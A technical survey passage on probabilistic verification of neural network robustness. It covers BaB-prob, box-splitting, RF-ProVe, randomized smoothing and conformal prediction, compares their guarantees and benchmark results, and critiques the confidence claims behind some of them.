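PROVEN makes a single pass and cannot tighten a loose result. BaB-prob, by Wang and Tsiotras, adds branch and bound. Its specification is P(f(X) > 0) ≥ η, and it answers "true" or "false". Each branch is a set of signs for some of the neurons, and the method brackets the probability that X falls in the branch and satisfies the property:

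1. Compute lower and upper linear functions for f and for every neuron, using the signs fixed in the branch.
2. For the lower probability, count the inputs for which these functions prove that f is positive and that every fixed neuron has its chosen sign.
3. For the upper probability, count the inputs for which the functions do not rule this out.
4. Add up both probabilities over all branches. Return "true" if the lower total reaches η, and "false" if the upper total is below η.
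5. Otherwise, take the branch with the widest gap and split it on the sign of one unstable neuron.

In the toy network at ε = 0.4 with uniform noise, the first pass bounds the probability between 86.1% and 100%. Splitting on the sign of 2x₁ + x₂ raises the lower bound to 88.9%. Splitting again, on y₁, makes the network linear in every branch, and both bounds become 98.8%. For η = 0.95 the answer is therefore "true", although a deterministic verifier would correctly call the same region unsafe.

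Since a network has finitely many neurons, the splits eventually remove all relaxation, and the two totals become equal. Wang and Tsiotras use this to prove that the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks, assuming the branch probabilities are exact.

They test two rules for choosing the neuron to split. The ordered version takes an unstable neuron from the earliest layer that has one, so its value is an exact linear function of the input within the branch. The ranked version ranks neurons by how much a split should improve the bound on f, then takes the best one for which the linear functions fail to determine the sign with probability at most 0.01. The ordered version usually does better on fully connected networks, and the ranked version on convolutional ones.

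### Where BaB-prob samples

The probability of a branch is the probability that several linear inequalities hold together. For Gaussian noise, a single inequality has a closed formula, but several require an integral in many dimensions. Wang and Tsiotras estimate each such probability from N = 100,000 random inputs. They then use Bernstein's inequality, which takes the variance of the estimate into account, to state the confidence of a "true" answer as at least

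1 − exp(−Nd²/(2V + 2d/3)).

Here d is the amount by which the estimated lower total exceeds η, and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the branches' lower probabilities p. With a single branch and η = 0.95, a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁴ requires an estimate about 0.3 percentage points above η. If the probability is divided among many branches that each have a small share, V approaches 0.95 and the required excess grows to about 1.3 percentage points.

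The stated 1 − 10⁻⁴ is an approximation. The formula needs the true values of p, which are unknown, so Wang and Tsiotras use the estimates instead. They also do not correct for repeated checks, although the program tests its stopping rule after every split and each test is another chance for the estimates to be too high. The choice of branches adds a small bias, because the program tends to split and re-estimate branches whose lower probability came out low and to keep those whose lower probability came out high.

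If the program reaches an answer with confidence below 1 − 10⁻⁴, it continues until the confidence reaches that level or time runs out. An answer still below that level at the time limit also counts as a success. Wang and Tsiotras report that more than 99.5% of successes exceeded 1 − 10⁻⁴. There is no minimum confidence for the rest, and the formula gives a confidence of zero when the estimate exactly equals η.

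With exact branch probabilities, BaB-prob's answer about P(f(X) > 0) ≥ η would be certain to be correct. Wang and Tsiotras estimate these probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with an approximate confidence, usually stated as above 1 − 10⁻⁴. This also gives up the method's main advantage over sampling the network. Every random input that counts toward a lower probability satisfies f > 0, which running it through the network would show directly. If the network handles 180 random inputs correctly, this supports P(f(X) > 0) ≥ 0.95 with 99.99% confidence, without any linear bounds or splits. Wang and Tsiotras use such direct sampling as the ground truth for their toy models.

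### Results on the competition's networks

Wang and Tsiotras tested η = 0.95 on networks from the 2025 competition, with 120 seconds per instance. The table gives the share of instances that each method decided. "Input splitting" is the probabilistic branch and bound of Boetius, Leue and Sutter, which splits the input region rather than branching on the neurons' signs.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Input splitting | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, ranked |
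|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| acasxu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| cersyve | 2–5 | 0% | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| collins_rul_cnn | 400–800 | 91.9% | 93.5% | 95.2% | 96.8% |
| relusplitter, digits | 784 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 100% | 96.3% |
| cora | 784–3,072 | 19.4% | 17.2% | 58.9% | 34.4% |
| relusplitter, photographs | 3,072 | 76.7% | 46.7% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
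| cifar100 | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 52.0% | 57.0% |

Neuron splits help most when there are many inputs. On the five-input acasxu networks, dividing the input region decides almost twice as many instances.

These percentages can't be compared with the competition's own results because the question is much easier. Wang and Tsiotras picked one region and one output condition at random from each original problem, and left out networks that were too large or had unsupported layers. They scaled Gaussian noise so that the ellipsoid containing 99.7% of it has the original radii as its half-axes. For a 784-pixel image, the noise in each pixel then has a standard deviation of about ε/30. A typical noisy image is at a Euclidean distance of 0.93ε from the original, while the corners of the competition's region are 28ε away. On cifar100, they doubled the radii because the original ones were too small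 to be a meaningful challenge.

They also describe cutting off the Gaussian noise outside the set that contains 99.7% of its probability. A 95% certificate computed with this cut-off supports only about 94.7% for the full Gaussian noise, which falls outside the set 0.3% of the time.

### Dividing the input region into boxes

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, bound the probability that a property holds without sampling. Their method cuts the input space into boxes and uses sound linear bounds to try to prove that the property holds everywhere in a box or nowhere in it. The lower limit on the probability is the total probability of the boxes where the property is proven to hold everywhere. The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of the boxes where it is proven to hold nowhere. The method then cuts the most probable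 undecided boxes and repeats.

For the toy network at ε = 0.4, cutting the ranges of the two inputs in turn gives the following limits on the probability of a violation under uniform noise. After each cut, CROWN proves one more box safe.

| Cut | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 50% | 100% |
| x₂ = 1 | 75% | 100% |
| x₁ = 0.2 | 87.5% | 100% |
| x₂ = 0.8 | 93.75% | 100% |
| x₁ = 0.3 | 96.875% | 100% |

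Five cuts are enough for η = 0.95, compared with two neuron splits. The result needs no confidence level because the probability of a box under uniform noise is its share of the area.

The method either cuts the longest side or uses interval propagation to try a cut along each input and chooses the one expected to give the best bounds. Neither rule uses random inputs. Boetius and colleagues prove that the probability of satisfying the property always lies between the two limits. They also prove that the method eventually decides the question if this probability is not exactly at the threshold and the probability that f equals zero is zero. Both results assume that there are no rounding errors.

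The method works for any distribution where the probability of a box has a closed form, which includes many mixtures and Bayesian networks. For correlated Gaussian noise, an extra linear layer at the front of the network turns independent noise into correlated noise. The specification can also combine several probabilities, for example by requiring that a hiring network accept disadvantaged applicants at a rate at least 80% of that for advantaged ones. On a robustness study with aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Boetius and colleagues report an average runtime of 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner.

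Samples can still help to place the cuts. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* draws random inputs in an undecided box, preferentially keeps those whose outputs are close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's leaves are smaller boxes whose sides tend to follow the boundary. CROWN then checks each leaf. If the samples miss a violation, the tree may make poor cuts and leave more boxes undecided, but CROWN will not certify an unsafe box as safe. For Gaussian inputs, the method guarantees that the true probability lies in the interval it returns, whatever samples it drew.

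The width of that interval depends on when the method stops. In theory, it stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen threshold. In the experiments, it stopped when no single undecided box exceeded the threshold, which puts no fixed limit on their total. The table shows what remained undecided in the versions that used parallel computing.

| Networks | Inputs | Threshold for one box | Total left undecided |
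|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.5% to 7.6% |
| Rocket landing | 9 | 10⁻³ | 7.9% to 65% |

On the nine collision-avoidance networks, the method took between 47 and 386 seconds, while simple input splitting, which always halves the longest side, did not finish within two hours on any of them. The method's settings came from a search over 250 combinations on one of these nine networks, so the comparison favours the new method somewhat. The results on nine inputs suggest that cutting boxes soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, even with well-placed cuts.

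### When the input distribution is uncertain

All of these calculations require an exact distribution. A probability box, or p-box, instead gives a lower and an upper curve for the probability that an input is at most a given value, and allows any distribution between them. The curves coincide when the distribution is known exactly, and they allow every distribution on an interval when only the interval is known, as in deterministic verification.

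Earlier work passed p-boxes through a network by bounding whole sets of values, which gives guaranteed but often loose results. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, instead pass a covering of sample points through a ReLU network. They prove that, if the covering is dense enough, the resulting samples represent the uncertainty in the output to within a stated error. They tested the method on the collision-avoidance networks, both as a verifier and as a measure of how loose the set-based results are. A regular grid with ten points per input would contain 100,000 points for these five-input networks and a billion for a network with nine inputs.

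### Regions where the property almost always holds

A probability does not tell an engineer which inputs to avoid. RF-ProVe, from *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, returns a set of boxes in which the property should hold almost everywhere:

1. Draw 20,000 uniform random inputs and record for each whether the property holds.
2. Train many shallow decision trees on these records. Every leaf of a tree is a box.
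3. Select the leaves that contain only inputs with the property. In each, draw n new inputs, and discard the box if any of them violates the property.
4. Estimate what share of all inputs with the property the accepted boxes contain, and stop when this reaches a target.

The formula for one-sided tolerance limits, n = ln δ/ln R, gives n = 1,379 for R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001. For one box tested with new inputs, RF-ProVe therefore guarantees with 99.9% confidence that the property holds on at least 99.5% of the box's volume.

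The paper extends this to the whole set of boxes, but the argument has several gaps. For 1,024 candidate boxes, the paper puts the total number of new inputs under 1.5 million. That matches 1,379 per box, with δ at 0.001 for each box separately. A confidence of 99.9% for all the boxes together would require about 2,761 inputs per box. The program also skips the new inputs if a leaf already contains n training points, but these points are not an independent test because the tree placed its cuts so that they would all have the property. Finally, the proof adds up the volumes of the boxes as if they did not overlap. If two boxes share nearly all of their volume but each has its unsafe 0.5% in the part it does not share, almost 1% of their union is unsafe.

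The theorem on how much of the safe area the boxes cover does not apply to the experiments. The experiments use a tree depth of 5, for which the theorem requires more than 44,000 training points even if the network has a single input, and far more if it has several. The reported shares are estimates from 10,000 samples, with a standard error of roughly 0.3 percentage points or more.

New samples can easily close all three gaps in the error guarantee. After the program finishes, one can draw new inputs uniformly from the union of the boxes and count the violations. This would test the whole set at once, regardless of how the program found it.

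ε-ProVe, the same group's earlier branch-and-bound method, makes a similar claim: with a stated confidence, only a small fraction of the returned volume violates the property. Boetius and colleagues describe it as giving a confidence interval, and prefer certain limits for high-risk uses. The gain from accepting some error is visible on the hardest control task in the RF-ProVe paper, where the target was to find 90% of the inputs with the property:

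| Method | Boxes or polytopes | Share found | Measured error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP, which is sound | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

### What the choice of distribution decides

Every guarantee here depends on how the inputs are distributed, and RF-ProVe's and ε-ProVe's use of volume amounts to assuming a uniform distribution. The choice can matter more than the quality of the bounds. In the toy network at ε = 0.4, the same square gives very different violation probabilities:

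| Source of the noise | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Gaussian with standard deviation ε/3, cut off at the edges | 0.006% |
| Uniform | 1.2% |
| Each input moves by exactly ε, up or down with equal chance | 25% |
| An attacker who can choose any point | 100% |

Dependence between inputs matters at least as much. For the earlier example f(x) = 0.5 − mean(x), with 784 inputs between −1 and 1, independent uniform noise violates the property with probability at most e⁻⁹⁸. If a change in lighting instead moves all pixels by the same uniformly distributed amount, each individual pixel has the same distribution as before, but the violation probability is 25%. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply here because it requires independent noise. PROVEN can handle correlated Gaussian noise, but the user has to supply the correlations.

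If the certified violation probability is very small, it can still give a useful bound when the assumed input distribution is wrong. If no input is more than M times as likely as assumed, the true violation probability is at most M times the certified one. With M = 100, a certified 0.01% becomes at most 1%. A certified 5%, the level in the BaB-prob experiments, gives no guarantee once M reaches 20, because the bound is then 100%. No finite M exists if an attacker chooses the inputs or if lighting changes all pixels together. Analytical bounds can certify probabilities as small as e⁻⁹⁸, while random sampling would need more than 10⁴² inputs to do so.

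The case for these methods is strongest when the noise comes from a physical process that engineers can measure. Weng and colleagues cite experiments in which random noise, without an attacker, caused errors in well-known image classifiers. The acceptable probability of a violation should depend on how often the network runs. If a camera takes 30 images per second with independent noise, a violation probability of 5% means an average of 1.5 violations per second, while 0.01% means one about every five and a half minutes.

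## Randomized smoothing, conformal prediction and sampling that guides a proof

A guarantee that assumes a random input fails against an attacker who can choose any input in the region. Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but its guarantee holds against such an attacker. This guarantee covers the smoothed classifier rather than the original network.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

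The smoothed classifier g returns the class that the base network is most likely to pick under Gaussian noise. Let σ be the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate, and let p be the probability of that class. If p is above one half, g returns the same class at every point whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

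Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the worst possible base network. Moving the input by δ moves the centre of the noise by δ. Among all base networks that give the top class probability p at x, the one whose top-class probability falls the most has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. That probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Because this is the worst case, the result needs no assumption about the base network's architecture or smoothness. A slightly longer formula gives a larger radius when the second most likely class has a probability well below 1 − p.

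The certification procedure estimates p from samples:

1. Draw 100 noisy copies of x and note the class that the base network picks most often.
2. Draw 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. Compute a lower confidence limit for p from this count, using the exact binomial distribution and an error probability of 0.1%.
4. If the limit exceeds one half, return the class and the radius that the formula gives for this limit. Otherwise abstain.

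The second batch must be new because a class chosen for being common in the first batch tends to be overrepresented there. The certificate can be false only if the lower limit exceeds the true p, which happens in at most 0.1% of runs. This confidence level holds for any number of samples, whereas the extreme-value correction in PT-LiRPA reaches its stated confidence only as the number of samples tends to infinity.

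For example, let σ be 0.25 and suppose that 99,000 of the 100,000 copies fall in the top class. The lower limit for p is then 0.989, Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, and the certified radius is 0.57. With 1,000 copies and the same 99% share, the radius would be about 0.49. If all 100,000 copies agree, the limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.81σ. A radius of 4σ requires about 218,000 copies that all agree, and 5σ requires about 24 million.

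The formula can give the exact distance to the nearest violation. In the toy network, the violation nearest to x₀ = (0, 1) is at a Euclidean distance of 0.460. Noise with σ = 0.25 causes a violation with probability 3.3%, and σΦ⁻¹(0.967) is also 0.460. The two values agree because the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is almost flat within reach of the noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a linear two-class classifier, smoothing leaves the predictions unchanged and the formula gives the true distance to the boundary.

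The certified region is a ball, while most regions in this report are boxes. A box of half-width ε in d dimensions fits inside the ball only if ε√d is at most the radius r. For a 784-pixel image and a radius of 0.57, ε can be at most 0.020. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants that use other noise distributions to certify regions of other shapes, and mentions several negative results about smoothing.

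### Why the noise reaches far enough

Uniform samples from a high-dimensional box almost never come near its corners, so PT-LiRPA could falsely certify that f(x) = 0.25 − ReLU(mean(x) − 0.5) is positive throughout a box of 784 inputs between −1 and 1. Smoothing does not certify this box. The property fails when the mean reaches 0.75, and the nearest such point is 21 away from the centre. With σ = 7.5, about 0.26% of noisy copies of the centre violate the property, and 100,000 copies give a certified radius of about 20.5, while the corners are 28 away.

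Randomized smoothing succeeds because it samples far outside the region it certifies. In this example, a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of 210 from the centre, ten times the certified radius. The smoothed prediction can change at a point in the ball only if at least half of the noisy copies of that point are violations. The noise around x would then hit those violations often enough to lower p.

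Noise this strong would make a real photograph unrecognizable, so σ has to be much smaller in practice. Cohen and colleagues train the base network on noisy images. A larger σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. The table gives their results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the procedure classifies correctly and certifies at the given radius.

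| σ | Accuracy without attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Smoothing also hides small failures of the base network. If the network misclassifies only a tiny ball of inputs 0.3 away from x, the noise almost never lands in that ball and p is close to 1. The certificate for g is correct, but an attacker who faces the base network can still exploit the failure. Because smoothing's radii apply to g, comparing them with the radii that Marzari and colleagues report for PT-LiRPA means comparing two different classifiers.

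The guarantee requires extra computation at every prediction. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting its class from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can force abstentions even inside the certified radius by moving the input to a point where the top class has barely more than half of the probability. But if the certificate is true, such an attack cannot raise the probability of returning a wrong class above 0.1% per prediction.

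### Output sets from calibration samples

Conformal prediction keeps the original network but again relies on random inputs. It is a statistical method that uses the spread of past observations to set a range for the next one. Two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, NNV (written in MATLAB) and its Python successor n2v, offer it for networks too large for their deterministic methods. They came fifth and eighth in the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues.

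NNV normally computes a reachable set, which contains the network's output for every input in the region. In conformal mode, it computes a set that contains the output for most inputs. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, describe the basic procedure:

1. Draw training inputs from the region and run them through the network. For each output k, compute the mean c and the largest deviation τ from it.
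2. Draw n new calibration inputs. Give each one a score, which is the largest value of |y − c|/τ over all outputs.
3. Sort the scores and take the ℓ-th smallest, s.
4. Return the box in which each output ranges from c − τs to c + τs.

A new input's output lies in the box exactly when the input's score is at most s. Each input has one score, however many outputs the network has, so the method needs no union bound over outputs. PT-LiRPA, by contrast, has to account separately for both ends of every neuron's range.

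The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence ψ, the calibration samples produce a set that contains the output of a new random input with probability at least R. Textbook conformal prediction combines these two probabilities into a single average over calibration samples and new inputs, which doesn't show how often the calibration samples produce a set with poor coverage.

The confidence is the probability that at least n − ℓ + 1 of n uniform random points fall below 1 − R. If s is the second-largest score, this is the same formula as for both ends of one neuron's sampled range. Conformal prediction is thus Wilks's tolerance limit applied to the score. With 8,000 calibration samples, Hashemi and colleagues obtain 99.9% coverage with 99.7% confidence. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) uses 9,230 samples to reach 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence. Using the largest score instead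 of the second-largest would require only 6,905 samples but give a larger box. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) applies the same argument about sorted samples to systems that evolve randomly over time.

### A surrogate's reachable set plus an error margin

A box often encloses a network's outputs loosely because the outputs tend to vary together. Hashemi and colleagues therefore use a surrogate, a second model that approximates the network and whose reachable set is easier to compute. The network's output is the surrogate's output plus an error. The surrogate's reachable set contains its output for every input. Applying the conformal procedure to the error gives a box that contains the error for at least a fraction R of inputs. Adding every point of the box to every point of the reachable set gives a set that contains the network's output for at least the same fraction of inputs. A poor surrogate makes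 this set larger but does not invalidate the guarantee.

NNV's *Conformal Prediction Setup* offers a linear model or a small ReLU network as the surrogate and sets both coverage and confidence to 99% by default. Hashemi and colleagues report that the ReLU surrogate from their earlier work fails when many pixels vary, because NNV runs out of time or memory while computing the surrogate's reachable set. They replace it with a "clipping block". This surrogate runs the original network and then moves the output to the nearest point in the convex hull of the training outputs, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. A compression step first reduces the number of dimensions, and a linear program then finds the nearest point.

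The clipped output cannot leave the hull, so the hull serves as the surrogate's reachable set and needs no further analysis. The hull contains no information about how the network behaves between samples, so with a clipping block the entire guarantee comes from the calibration samples.

The method can handle very large networks because its running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to process an input. Hashemi and colleagues tested it on segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel of an image.

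| Images | Parameters | Network outputs | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Retinal scans | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| Road scenes (CamVid) | 12.5 million | 8.3 million | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Road scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.9 million | 2.5 million | 99% | 3.5 min |

The first three rows use the clipping block, and the last uses only the basic box. In a separate test on a network with 60 hidden layers, the target was to miss at most 0.01% of outputs. The basic box missed 0.0013% of a million new outputs, and the set from the clipping block missed 0.0012%.

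Tumlin and colleagues applied the conformal mode to TinyYOLO, an object detector from the competition. They chose three of its 72 instances at random and got "unsat" for each in 111 to 132 seconds. Here "unsat" means the conformal set contains no unsafe output.

Simple counting would support the same answer. The conformal set contains the outputs of at least ℓ of the n calibration inputs, so if it excludes every unsafe output, at least ℓ calibration inputs satisfy the property. The binomial distribution then gives the same coverage and confidence without a surrogate. The set is more useful when there are several properties to check, because one confidence level covers all of them, including any added later. It can also be the input to another stage of analysis, and Tumlin and colleagues note that any such analysis gives a probabilistic answer.

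### What 99.9% coverage means for an attacker

The guarantee does not limit the worst-case output. For the earlier example f(x) = 0.5 − mean(x), with 784 coordinates between −1 and 1, a conformal set from 9,230 samples would typically run from about 0.42 to 0.58. This set contains the outputs for far more than 99.9% of inputs, but it leaves out every violation, including the output of −0.5 that an attacker reaches by setting every coordinate to 1.

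Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge that the set may omit some outputs. Hashemi and colleagues are less careful with their terminology. They define a pixel as robust if its label stays the same under all permitted perturbations, but their algorithm also marks a pixel as robust when it has established this only for a set with 99.9% coverage. They suggest, as future work, a version of conformal prediction that tolerates changes in the input distribution.

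The difference matters in their comparison with smoothing on Cityscapes. For balls with radii from 0.17 to 0.82, two smoothing methods left between 5% and 39% of pixels uncertified, and the conformal box left less than 0.08%. The smoothing guarantee covers every point in the ball but applies to the smoothed network, while the conformal guarantee concerns random points in the ball. Each image has 6.3 million colour values. If these values run from 0 to 1, a random point in the largest ball changes each one by about 0.0003, less than a tenth of the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Within the same ball, an attacker can change 11,000 values by two steps each, or a single value by four fifths of its range. The low share of uncertified pixels therefore mainly reflects how harmless random perturbations of this size are.

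### Samples that propose, proofs that decide

Sampling can also help a deterministic verifier without making its answer uncertain, if the verifier checks whatever it infers from the samples. LinSyn and SOL do this for activation functions. They use samples to propose tight linear bounds on the function and make sure the bounds are valid before using them.

Such a check is feasible because an activation function usually has only one or two inputs. The sigmoid function, for example, rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 1/4. Suppose a proposed upper line for the range from −2 to 4 has a slope between 0 and 1/4 and lies on or above the function at 601 points spaced 0.01 apart. The gap between line and function changes at a rate of at most 1/4, and no point in the range is more than 0.005 from a grid point. The line can therefore be too low by at most 0.00125, and raising it by that amount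 makes it valid on the whole range. The check takes 601 evaluations of a simple function, whatever the size of the network. The same grid for a function of 784 inputs would need 601⁷⁸⁴ points, so this approach cannot verify a network directly.

The under-approximation method of Xue and colleagues (2023) combines a sound range for a neuron's values with one that may be too narrow. The narrow range is used to estimate where the values usually lie, and the sound range ensures that the linear bound is valid everywhere. Suppose the sound range of a sigmoid neuron is [0, 6] and all samples fall between 1 and 2. The sigmoid bends downward on [0, 6], so any tangent to it is a valid upper bound there. Between 1 and 2, the tangent at z = 3, the middle of the sound range, lies up to 0.13 above the function, while the tangent at z = 1.5 lies at most 0.012 above it. Near 6, the tangent at 1.5 is looser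 than the one at 3 but still valid.

This technique helps less with ReLU, because ReLU's usual upper line is already the lowest one that is valid on the sound range. Samples can only guide the choice of the lower line's slope, which α-CROWN already optimizes. PT-LiRPA gets its tighter upper lines from narrower ranges, so a deterministic version would have to prove that those ranges are sound.

### Checking a sampled neuron range

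A proposed upper limit U for a neuron is valid if the neuron's value never exceeds U in the region. Proving this is itself a verification problem. A backward pass can confirm U only if it computes a limit at least as tight, which makes the proposal unnecessary. A useful check therefore requires more computation than a backward pass, usually through splitting.

In the toy network at ε = 2, the corrected samples of Marzari and colleagues suggest that y₁ never exceeds 22.28. The best backward pass gives only 24.5, but a split on the sign of z₁ is enough for a proof:

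- If z₁ ≤ 0, then a = 0 and y₁ = −2b, which is never positive.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then a = z₁. Replacing b with its lower line 0.5z₂ gives y₁ ≤ 4z₁ − z₂ = 11x₁, which is at most 22.

Two short calculations thus prove the exact upper limit, 22, and interval propagation gives the exact lower limit, −36. With this proven range, the lower bound of −34.55 on the output is deterministic and only slightly below the −34.4 from the sampled ranges. The uncorrected sample maximum of 21.9 would fail the check because y₁ equals 22 at (2, 1.5).

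In larger networks, the first difficulty is the number of checks. In the digit network with two layers of 1,024 neurons, interval propagation settles the first layer, but the second still has 2,048 range ends to check. At one second each, checking them in sequence would take 34 minutes, while Marzari and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN 200 seconds for each image instance. Some checks would take much longer than a second because the problem is NP-hard.

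The second difficulty is that many proposals would be false, because uniform samples in high dimensions can miss most of a neuron's range. A gradient search for each neuron's extremes would give better proposals. When a check fails and returns an input, the verifier can widen the proposed range to include the neuron's value at that input and try again.

A verifier could save time by checking only the ranges that matter most. If a neuron's input takes both signs in the samples, the neuron is certainly unstable, and no proof can exclude the kink from its range. If the samples show only one sign, proving that the sign never changes makes the neuron's relaxation exact. A check can tighten a limit by at most the gap between its sampled and sound values. In the toy network, that gap is 2.6 for the upper limit of y₁, and the proof recovers 2.5 of it.

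## Measured gains over deterministic bounds

PT-LiRPA uses unproven neuron ranges obtained by sampling, and its stated confidence does not follow from its theory, so the case for it depends largely on experiments. Marzari and colleagues compared it with exact output ranges on one network, with other certification methods on seven networks, and with the verifier α,β-CROWN on 173 competition instances.

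### Exact output ranges on one image

The first comparison used one image, 350,000 samples and the digit network with two layers of 1,024 neurons. A mixed-integer program computed the exact range of each of the ten class scores. In the preprint, Marzari and colleagues list these ranges next to the bounds from α-CROWN, with and without sampled neuron ranges. The last two columns below show how much wider each method's interval is than the exact range.

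| Score | Exact range | Excess width, α-CROWN | Excess width, α-CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17.26 to −15.49 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 36.94 to 39.06 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 3 | −6.64 to −4.39 | 1.09 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 3.39 to 5.95 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 3.18 to 5.61 | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| 6 | −14.97 to −12.45 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| 7 | −10.65 to −8.49 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 12.11 to 14.34 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
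| 9 | −4.97 to −2.91 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | −17.94 to −15.24 | 0.89 | 0.34 |

Every PT-LiRPA interval contains the exact one and extends at least 0.11 beyond it at each end. On average, the α-CROWN intervals are 0.90 wider than the exact ones and the PT-LiRPA intervals are 0.38 wider, so sampling removed about 58% of the excess width.

The tighter bounds do not change the verdict on this image. α-CROWN alone proves that score 2 is at least 36.38 and that no other score exceeds 14.82, so the network is robust on this region.

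The result is also very weak evidence for a confidence of 99%. All ten intervals depend on the same neuron ranges, so they amount to one trial, which a procedure with a 50% failure rate would pass half the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% would take 299 runs, each with fresh samples and none failing; 99% confidence would take 459. Even then, the result would apply only to that network and region, whereas the theorem covers all networks and regions.

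Another test would check the neuron ranges, since the stated confidence applies to them and not to the output. Interval propagation gives the exact ranges of all 1,024 first-layer neurons with very little computation, so each run could compare the 2,048 corrected endpoints with their true values. Marzari and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Certified radii

The second experiment measured the largest ε that each method could certify, averaged over ten random test images per network. CROWN was the deterministic baseline. In the table, "3×1024" means three layers of 1,024 neurons.

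| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Smoothing | PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2×1024, ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| Digits 3×1024, ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| Digits 2×1024, tanh | 0.0183 | 0.0292 | 0.0230 | 0.0295 |
| Digits 3×1024, tanh | 0.0124 | 0.0136 | 0.0129 | 0.0257 |
| Digits 4×1024, sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 |
| Photographs 5×2048, ReLU | 0.00241 | 0.00264 | 0.00778 | 0.00874 |
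| Photographs 7×1024, ReLU | 0.00198 | 0.00209 | 0.00626 | 0.00471 |

PT-LiRPA's radius is between 1.6 and 3.6 times CROWN's. It is the largest in every row except the last, where smoothing's radius is a third larger. The paper prints the ratio of PT-LiRPA to smoothing in that row as "0X", but the correct value is 0.75.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret with ten images. On the first network, PT-LiRPA leads PROVEN by 0.0002, but its radii have a standard deviation of 0.021 across images. In the last row, smoothing leads PT-LiRPA by 0.0016, with standard deviations of 0.0061 for smoothing and 0.0027 for PT-LiRPA.

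The radii in the four columns also carry different guarantees. CROWN's radius is proven for the original network, while PROVEN's may include points where the network fails. Smoothing's radius applies to the smoothed classifier. PT-LiRPA's guarantee is the same as CROWN's, except that it holds with a given confidence.

Marzari and colleagues write that all methods ran on the same images, but they say in a table note that they copied PROVEN's figures from its paper because the code was unavailable. For the 3×1024 ReLU network, CROWN's radius is 0.02397 in that paper, whereas Marzari and colleagues measured 0.03112, so the images or the settings must differ. PROVEN's radius is 1.47 times CROWN's in the PROVEN paper. Applying the same ratio to the newer CROWN radius would give PROVEN a radius of about 0.046 and reduce PT-LiRPA's advantage over it from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.45. The copied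 figure is also for a probability of 99.99%, not the 99% in the PROVEN column's heading, although PROVEN's radius hardly depends on this choice.

The comparison with smoothing can't be interpreted because the paper states neither the noise level nor how it converts a Euclidean radius into an ε per pixel. If 0.0461 is an ε per pixel, the ball that contains the box has a radius of 1.29. Certifying that radius with 100,000 noisy copies requires noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.34. If 0.0461 is itself the Euclidean radius, the largest box inside the ball has an ε of only 0.0016, far less than CROWN's.

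### When a larger radius is an error

A larger certified radius is an improvement only if the network is robust out to that radius. A sound method like CROWN guarantees this. A method that can issue false certificates may get a larger radius because of its errors.

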